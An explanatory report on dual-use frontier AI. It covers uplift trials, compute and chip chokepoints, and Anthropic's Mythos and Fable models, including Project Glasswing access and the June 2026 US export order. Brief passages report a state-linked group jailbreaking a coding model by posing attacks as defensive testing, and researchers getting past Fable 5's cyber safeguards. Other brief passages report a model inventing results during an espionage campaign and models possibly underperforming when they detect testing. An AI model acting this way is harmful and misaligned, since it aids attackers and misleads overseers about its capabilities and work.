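# Dual-use risk in frontier AI: how model evaluation, chips and data flows became sources of international influence

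## Dual-use AI and the sources of international influence

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The term comes from export control, the body of law that governs which goods may leave a country and who may receive them, and for decades it was mostly associated with machine tools, chemicals and electronics. Artificial intelligence (AI) specialists now apply it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For example, a model that can help a hospital secure its network can also help a criminal break into it.

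Governments have responded by claiming a say in who tests these models, who may use them, who gets the chips that train and run them, and what data crosses borders. A few companies in a few countries supply the leading models and most of the chips, so one government's decision can cut off access in many other countries. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls access to frontier models, and to the chips, energy and data behind them, "a lever of statecraft". The claim is easy to overstate, since a government can restrict access without gaining any influence abroad.

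### Two meanings of dual-use

Under European Union law, dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can be used for both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of Regulation (EU) 2021/821. The definition also covers anything that could contribute to the design, production or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* explains. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, is based on the same pairing of civil and military use. Its *Initial Elements* (1996) give the purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of such items. Each participating state decides what to export under its own national policies, and the Arrangement itself issues no licences.

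AI researchers use "dual-use" more broadly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual-use dilemma" in which large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) bring great benefits to society and may also empower misuse. This meaning separates helpful from harmful purposes rather than civilian from military ones, so the misuser may be a soldier, a fraudster, a terrorist group or a lone amateur. An export officer who works with the older meaning looks for a foreign military buyer, and could miss a worrying customer who lives in the exporting country and pays for a monthly subscription.

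A machine tool is fairly easy to classify because export lists can describe it by measurable properties, such as its number of cutting axes and how precisely it repeats a movement, that stay much the same after the sale. A general-purpose model has no such specification. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so a rule that took the skill away from attackers would also take it away from defenders. Advances in cyber skills moved frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, into what the think tank ORF Middle East calls "state-mediated distribution".

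A model's capability is also not fixed at release. *Scaffolding* is software that lets a model plan, use outside tools and act on the results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that scaffolding can make a system more capable than the bare model, and can even restore help that the bare model would refuse. An official who classified the model at release would therefore have assessed only part of the system that people later run.

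A working model consists of its architecture and its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and the weights can be copied like any other file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) groups trained models with data and algorithms as intangible goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A developer can still monitor, refuse or disconnect users if it offers only hosted access, where they send questions over the internet and never receive the weights. It gives up that control when it publishes an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, because nobody can recall the copies.

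### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A model's technical description gives officials little information about what people can do with it, so governments and developers test this directly. They mainly measure "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines, in the context of AI safety research, as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. Its size depends on the person, the task, and the resources the person could already use. If 10 of 100 beginners complete a task with an ordinary internet connection, and 15 of 100 complete it when they also have a model, the model has raised the success rate by five percentage points, or by half.

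*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work, without guidance, through five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

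Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial detected no benefit from AI, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed one. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures suggest a small benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team monitored, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

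The results differ for work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices answer hard biology questions and complete coding and design tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The two findings are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes them to mean that AI may add much more help with digital analysis than with physical work, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of a healthy cell, better than text.

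Both teams tested models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls the added help in biology "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", and notes that a model may perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers a much larger exercise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, with 527 teams of testers and 67 subject experts. The added help was below the study's risk threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological topics, and biology was the least concern.

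The choice of comparison can matter as much as the sample size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam, a model from late 2026, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese open-weight model, rather than with internet access alone. The trial was too small to yield a statistically significant result, but the baseline poses a problem for any government that hopes to restrict a capability. Once a strong model is free to download, each later model adds less to what a malicious user already has, so the case for restricting the later model weakens even though the capability available to users has grown.

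Testing whether a user can actually obtain the help requires a different test, because the answer depends on safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from assisting with harmful tasks. A capability test removes these safeguards as far as possible. Hong and colleagues used models with no safety classifiers, so their results don't show how often a public product would refuse. A safeguard test leaves the protections on and measures how often, and with how much effort, a tester gets past them. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on this, as 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards, but a survey answer is no substitute for a deliberate attempt to get past them.

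Only the developer of a hosted model can provide a version with its filters off, so a government that wants to test the model's full capabilities has to ask or compel the developer to share it. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and anyone with the skill can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

### Why compute became a handle

Tests come after a model has been built, so researchers who wanted governments to be able to act sooner turned to compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. Sastry and colleagues set out the case for this approach in February 2024. AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms spread easily, whereas compute comes from physical hardware. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips, and officials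 can count both the chips and the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a training run. A handful of companies also dominate the main steps of chip production.

A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, a Silicon Valley firm, has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026). Only the Dutch company ASML can build the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, according to *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026).

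In a paper from early 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued that control of compute could let governments see who is building what, steer chips towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. American limits on chip exports and laws that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute both fit this reasoning. The paper also lists weaknesses. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, and a small specialised model can be dangerous without much compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips, evade the rules and build their own supply chain. They also worried about privacy and about how much power the controls would place in a few hands. Events have tested several of these weaknesses since the paper was written.

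### What crosses the border

Chips travel in crates. Most of the rest of the AI economy travels as data, in five main forms:

- personal data, such as health, location or financial records
- training data, the text, images and code from which a model learns
- prompts, the questions and files that users send to a hosted model, often in another country
- answers, which a rival can collect in bulk and use to train a model of its own (distillation)
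- model weights, whose transfer hands over the model itself

Data flows give different governments different opportunities for influence. A ministry that relies on a model hosted abroad sends prompts to foreign servers every working day. The government with authority over those servers may have legal means to read the prompts, and may also have the means to block the answers.

### Hubs, chokepoints and markets

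In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) use finance and the internet to explain how states gain power from economic networks. Banks, companies and users tend to join whatever hub others already use, because joining it is cheaper and more useful than starting another. Over time, much of the traffic comes to run through a few hubs, most of them in rich countries and above all in the United States. Businesses built these hubs for profit and efficiency, but a state with authority over one can also use it to collect the information that passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

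To use its position in a network, a state also needs laws and agencies that can compel whoever runs the hub. In finance, the United States and its allies had both, so they could obtain records from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network through which banks send each other payment messages, and shut countries out of it. On the internet, according to Farrell and Newman, Washington could gather vast amounts of information but lacked the domestic institutions to make American companies cut others out of the network. For AI, then, knowing a developer's home country is of little use without knowing what its government can legally order the developer to do.

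The theory has limits. Oil has many sellers and no single point of control, so no such network forms around it. States that trade less are harder to hurt. And users stay with a hub only while leaving would be worse for them. Farrell and Newman observe that after the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, Beijing began to reconsider whether to rely on foreign chipmakers at all. Farrell told Krugman (2026), in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that he and Newman had never considered the arrangement stable, because the more a power uses its chokepoints, the more others defend themselves or retaliate. He now describes a security dilemma in which each government collects chokepoints for its own safety and all of them end up less safe.

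The *Brussels effect* is a different mechanism. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how EU rules spread through the world without treaties or the cooperation of other states. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for it:

1. The jurisdiction has a large consumer market.
2. It has the institutions to regulate that market.
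3. It has the political will to set strict rules.
4. The rules concern something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
5. Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to make one product for the strict market and another for everyone else.

Where these conditions hold, companies follow the EU rule worldwide to avoid the cost of complying with several regimes (the de facto effect). Foreign governments may then adopt similar laws (the de jure effect), sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them. For AI, the fifth condition looks the most doubtful. A company that serves its model from its own computers can block a feature in one region, or release it there later, in which case the rule doesn't change what the company offers elsewhere. Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, argues more broadly that economic power has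 shifted from writing rules to controlling supply, with China's hold on critical minerals as the leading example.

### From dependence to influence

The argument that control over AI gives a state influence over others has four steps, and it needs all of them:

1. *Dependence.* A state, or its companies and public services, relies on foreign models, chips or data services.
2. *Control of a chokepoint.* Another government has authority over a point through which that supply must pass.
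3. *A credible threat.* That government can withhold the supply, and the dependent state believes that it might.
4. *Changed behaviour.* The dependent state does something that it would not otherwise have done.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. But a country that cannot build the best model may still manage without it. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business workloads, at a fraction of the price of American proprietary models. If so, dependence on American models is serious only for work that needs the best models, such as advanced cyber defence. If a state lost access and switched to a substitute quickly and cheaply, that would be evidence against the argument that dependence gives the supplier influence.

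Fishman offers three tests for control. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must hold a dominant share of the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and the controlling side must be able to inflict far more harm than it suffers. He gives medical masks as an example of a false chokepoint. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and shelves emptied when Beijing curbed exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Smuggled chips, processing power rented abroad or freely copied weights would undermine control over AI in much the same way.

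A threat to cut off technology has to be believable without driving the customer away. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only while the capability gap stays large and allies trust the terms enough to stay. Fishman argues that a government that wants to deter a rival should sell it more technology, let dependence grow and keep the cut-off in reserve, while one that wants to weaken the rival should cut it off now. He finds both policies in the Trump administration's handling of chips. Evidence that a government repeatedly withdraws its threats, or that its own companies cannot afford to see them carried out, would weaken this part of the argument.

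Changed behaviour is the hardest step to prove. Fishman distinguishes three uses of economic pressure: signalling disapproval, weakening an adversary (attrition) and changing its policy (coercion). In his reading, American chip controls on China were a strategy of attrition under both Biden and Trump. They could slow Chinese AI by years and still give Washington no influence over Beijing's decisions. Evidence of influence would be a policy change that followed a threat, went in the direction the threatening government wanted, and was not better explained by domestic politics or commercial interest. A state may also respond by building its own chips and models. That changes its behaviour but makes it less dependent on the supplier, and over several years could undermine the argument that the supplier has influence more than open defiance would.

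Influence through markets needs a separate test because the Brussels effect does not require the EU to threaten another government. The effect is present when a developer chooses to apply a European rule to customers outside Europe, or a foreign legislature chooses to copy the rule, without being required to. If a developer builds a special version for Europe or keeps its model out of Europe, that would be evidence that the rule does not have this effect.

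## Claude Mythos Preview: a company and a government choose who gets access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it did not plan to release to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that is known for its security and runs many firewalls. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

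Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely. It therefore offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

### Who got the model, and who chose them

Anthropic chose who got access first. It named eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Meanwhile, it was talking to American officials about what the model could do in attack and defence.

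On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. The expansion followed several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. This means only that some organisation in each country had access, not necessarily its government.

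A week later Anthropic gave a small number of Glasswing partners a successor, Mythos 5. Three days after that, an American export control order led it to withdraw the model worldwide, and from then on the US government had a direct say in who could use it. On 26 June the government cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that four days later the company was still coordinating with the government over the remaining partners, domestic and international. Anthropic's own criteria had concerned the importance of an organisation's code, but now only American organisations could get access first.

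ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is the clearest case of a public body that had to wait for access. On 2 June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access, which was premature, at least for ENISA. The EU had negotiated an agreement with Anthropic in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that a month later a European Commission spokesperson was still hoping to intensify talks about access. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then a newer version existed, Mythos 5.1, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond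 test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, had already examined Mythos Preview in April.

### Why states want the capability

Governments already had evidence that AI models could do much of the work of a cyberattack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes as the first documented largely autonomous espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state got Anthropic's coding model to carry out the attacks by presenting them as defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while human operators stepped in at a few decision points.

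The group targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into only a few. Its tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Even so, the campaign suggested that a shortage of skilled people would limit the number of attacks less than it once had.

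Woodward and Rogoyski recount figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. No public model finished the attack, and the models' activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect. But a full attempt cost about £65, so an attacker could make a hundred attempts for £6,500 and accept a low success rate.

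AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

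AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-defended organisation. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, and that the tests could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

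### How the order of access distributes security

An organisation with early access can run the model over its own code, check the findings, write patches and install them before an attacker has a comparable tool. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 open-source software flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were serious.

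Organisations outside the programme have the same kinds of flaws in their systems but find them later. Early access is therefore valuable and scarce, and whoever grants it influences whose systems become safer first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies' selective programmes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity.

Much of the benefit spreads to people without access to the model. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and anyone who installs the update is protected from them. But ministries, banks and grid operators also use software they wrote themselves, which nobody else is likely to search for flaws. That software probably won't get the same scrutiny until their own defenders have access.

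By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after they discover it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. ENISA's three-month wait was about as long as the full 90 days. Woodward and Rogoyski compare a state in this position to an under-resourced organisation with old systems, which faces stronger attackers and cannot get the new defences.

They also concede that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its tests and recommended regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, none of which requires a frontier model.

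Anthropic's own figures support the objection. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the 90-day period remained, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. A ministry that takes months to install updates would probably gain more from installing them faster than from access to Mythos. Early access is most useful to organisations that already handle basic security well and to the makers of widely used software.

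Another objection is that rivals catch up too quickly for access to matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some reports, including The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, had put the two models level, but Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview.

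Mythos Preview's lead is less certain in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

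So the advantage probably lasts months rather than years. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. Any one model therefore gives influence only briefly, but each new release starts the wait again, as ENISA found with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of multi-step attacks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, about the same as Mythos 5.1 and well below the 76.3% of Mythos 5.2, the current version. The comparison is rough because each company's models faced different tasks.

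It also matters which developers catch up with Anthropic. Axios reported that the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. That made the delay less harmful, but OpenAI is subject to the same government as Anthropic. A Chinese open-weight model would be outside US government control, although in July the strongest one still trailed the best American models on attack tests.

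### Allied access since July 2026

The earlier arrangement did not return when the June order ended. In early July, Axios reported that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again whenever it chose. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for "trusted partners and strategic partners" to be included in the process so that they could apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

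Access has widened since then. Anthropic first put Mythos 5 behind Claude Security, a product that scans business customers' code and recommends fixes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. ENISA's access followed in September. On 6 October the company opened applications for its Mythos models through an expanded scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

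- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- *Red Team Access* is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. It allows up to 75 users, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
- *Specialized Access* is for authorised attacks on the most critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users and has no target date, because Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government".

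Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, is available through the same scheme.

An independent researcher can now apply for a stronger model than the one Anthropic reserved for about 50 organisations in April, so access for most defensive work was scarce for only about six months. The American government now has influence mainly at the top level of access, where it takes part in the review that a European team would need to test its own interbank network.

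Foreign users also have to share information. By default, Anthropic keeps the data of Mythos users for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A foreign agency that searches its own systems for weaknesses may therefore leave a record of them with an American company. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect arises from this kind of position, although there is no public evidence that the US government has used it. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

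There is less evidence that control over access has changed what allies do. In late June, while the restrictions were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios reported both the restrictions and the decision to join, but did not report that one was exchanged for the other. The EU also sent a delegation to Washington to prepare a dialogue on technology that is expected to include frontier models, but the Commission's spokesperson said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The German Marshall Fund argues that the June suspension gave the EU a new reason to build its own alternatives, which would weaken American influence over time.

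## The June 2026 order that withdrew two AI models worldwide

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours no customer, American or foreign, could use either of them. Washington had restricted hardware before, but it had never used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The models were Mythos 5, which only a few Glasswing partners had received, and Fable 5, which was for the general public and ran on the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards.

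### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that his company's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It is unclear whether the White House had asked for the test.

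At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had provided only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

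Company staff and officials then met almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for more than 100 American institutions named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer at an American company in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French ministry still needed a licence. Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone.

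On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane is a law firm whose client had sued the government over the order, so its criticism comes from one side of the dispute, but it quotes the clause directly.

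### Why a rule against foreigners shut out Americans

The order covered every destination outside the United States and every foreign national inside it. In US export rules, a foreign national is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic might have been able to block users abroad by estimating their locations from their internet addresses. That would not have been enough, because the order also barred, for example, an Italian student in Boston but not her American roommate.

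The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Spencer Fane puts the time to comply at about 90 minutes. Because each mistake carried penalties and the product was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, the company switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

### Whether use of a hosted model is an export

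The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, usually works from a list. Exporters look up an item's classification number to see which destinations require a licence. No entry covered these models. The Biden administration had written one for model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS rescinded that rule under Trump in May 2025.

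Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. Such letters take effect without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers connected with China. This letter was new in covering every foreign national in the world.

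Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order easily. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 in the federal export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd to base a worldwide ban on this section, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government's best answer is probably the risk of diversion, since a foreign intelligence service could easily evade a ban limited to listed countries by signing up through a front company in a friendly one. Lutnick did refer to "diversion risks" in his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

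The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section.

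Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He contrasted "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. His account describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but it doesn't settle whether a letter based on section 4817 has to meet that section's own requirements.

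A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The regulations recognise two relevant kinds of export. The first is sending or taking an item out of the United States. The second is the deemed export. Under § 734.13(b), any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California gives controlled chip designs to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil.

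The Harvard Law Review essay argues that ordinary use of Fable 5 involves no release, because the user gets answers but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. If access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using the models.

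Users abroad raise a similar difficulty, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone in Toronto asks a question. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, because it thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

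The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on § 734.7, which exempts software that has been widely disseminated. This argument is weaker, and it is hard to reconcile with the first. If Anthropic says its users never receive the model, it would struggle to argue that it has distributed the model to the public.

### The legal case for the government

Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology as well as goods. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability these controls exist to govern. On this view, it would be strange if officials could stop the sale of a modest hacking tool but not access to a model that can write better ones on request.

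The case is easiest to make for the model weights. Even the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to them probably counts as a release. But a rule limited to weights would have left the public service running and mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that those researchers might include the people needed to fix the safeguards.

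The government could cite distillation to justify applying the order to ordinary users. If a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, access begins to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities this way.

The essay replies by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet § 734.13(a)(2) leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a chatbot. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because BIS wrote an explicit exception for object code but none for hosted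 models. Distillation also takes a massive number of questions, so it would better justify limits on bulk use than a ban on one user asking one question.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead base its case on the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool could therefore be controlled technology. Because the user plainly receives that answer, the government would avoid the argument about release.

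It would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued, though. He applied the licence requirement to the models by name and did not identify any type of answer or controlled item, so a request for help with a wedding speech needed a licence, as did a request for attack code. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban could keep dangerous answers from foreigners, and the two sides disagreed about that.

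Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Judging by the published rules, the objection looks stronger for ordinary users, and the government's position looks strongest for employees who handle model weights.

No court has decided the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington. It depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek a preliminary order to block enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion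 LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), its lawyers argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. They also argued, among other claims, that the model and its answers were informational materials, which another statute protects from some controls.

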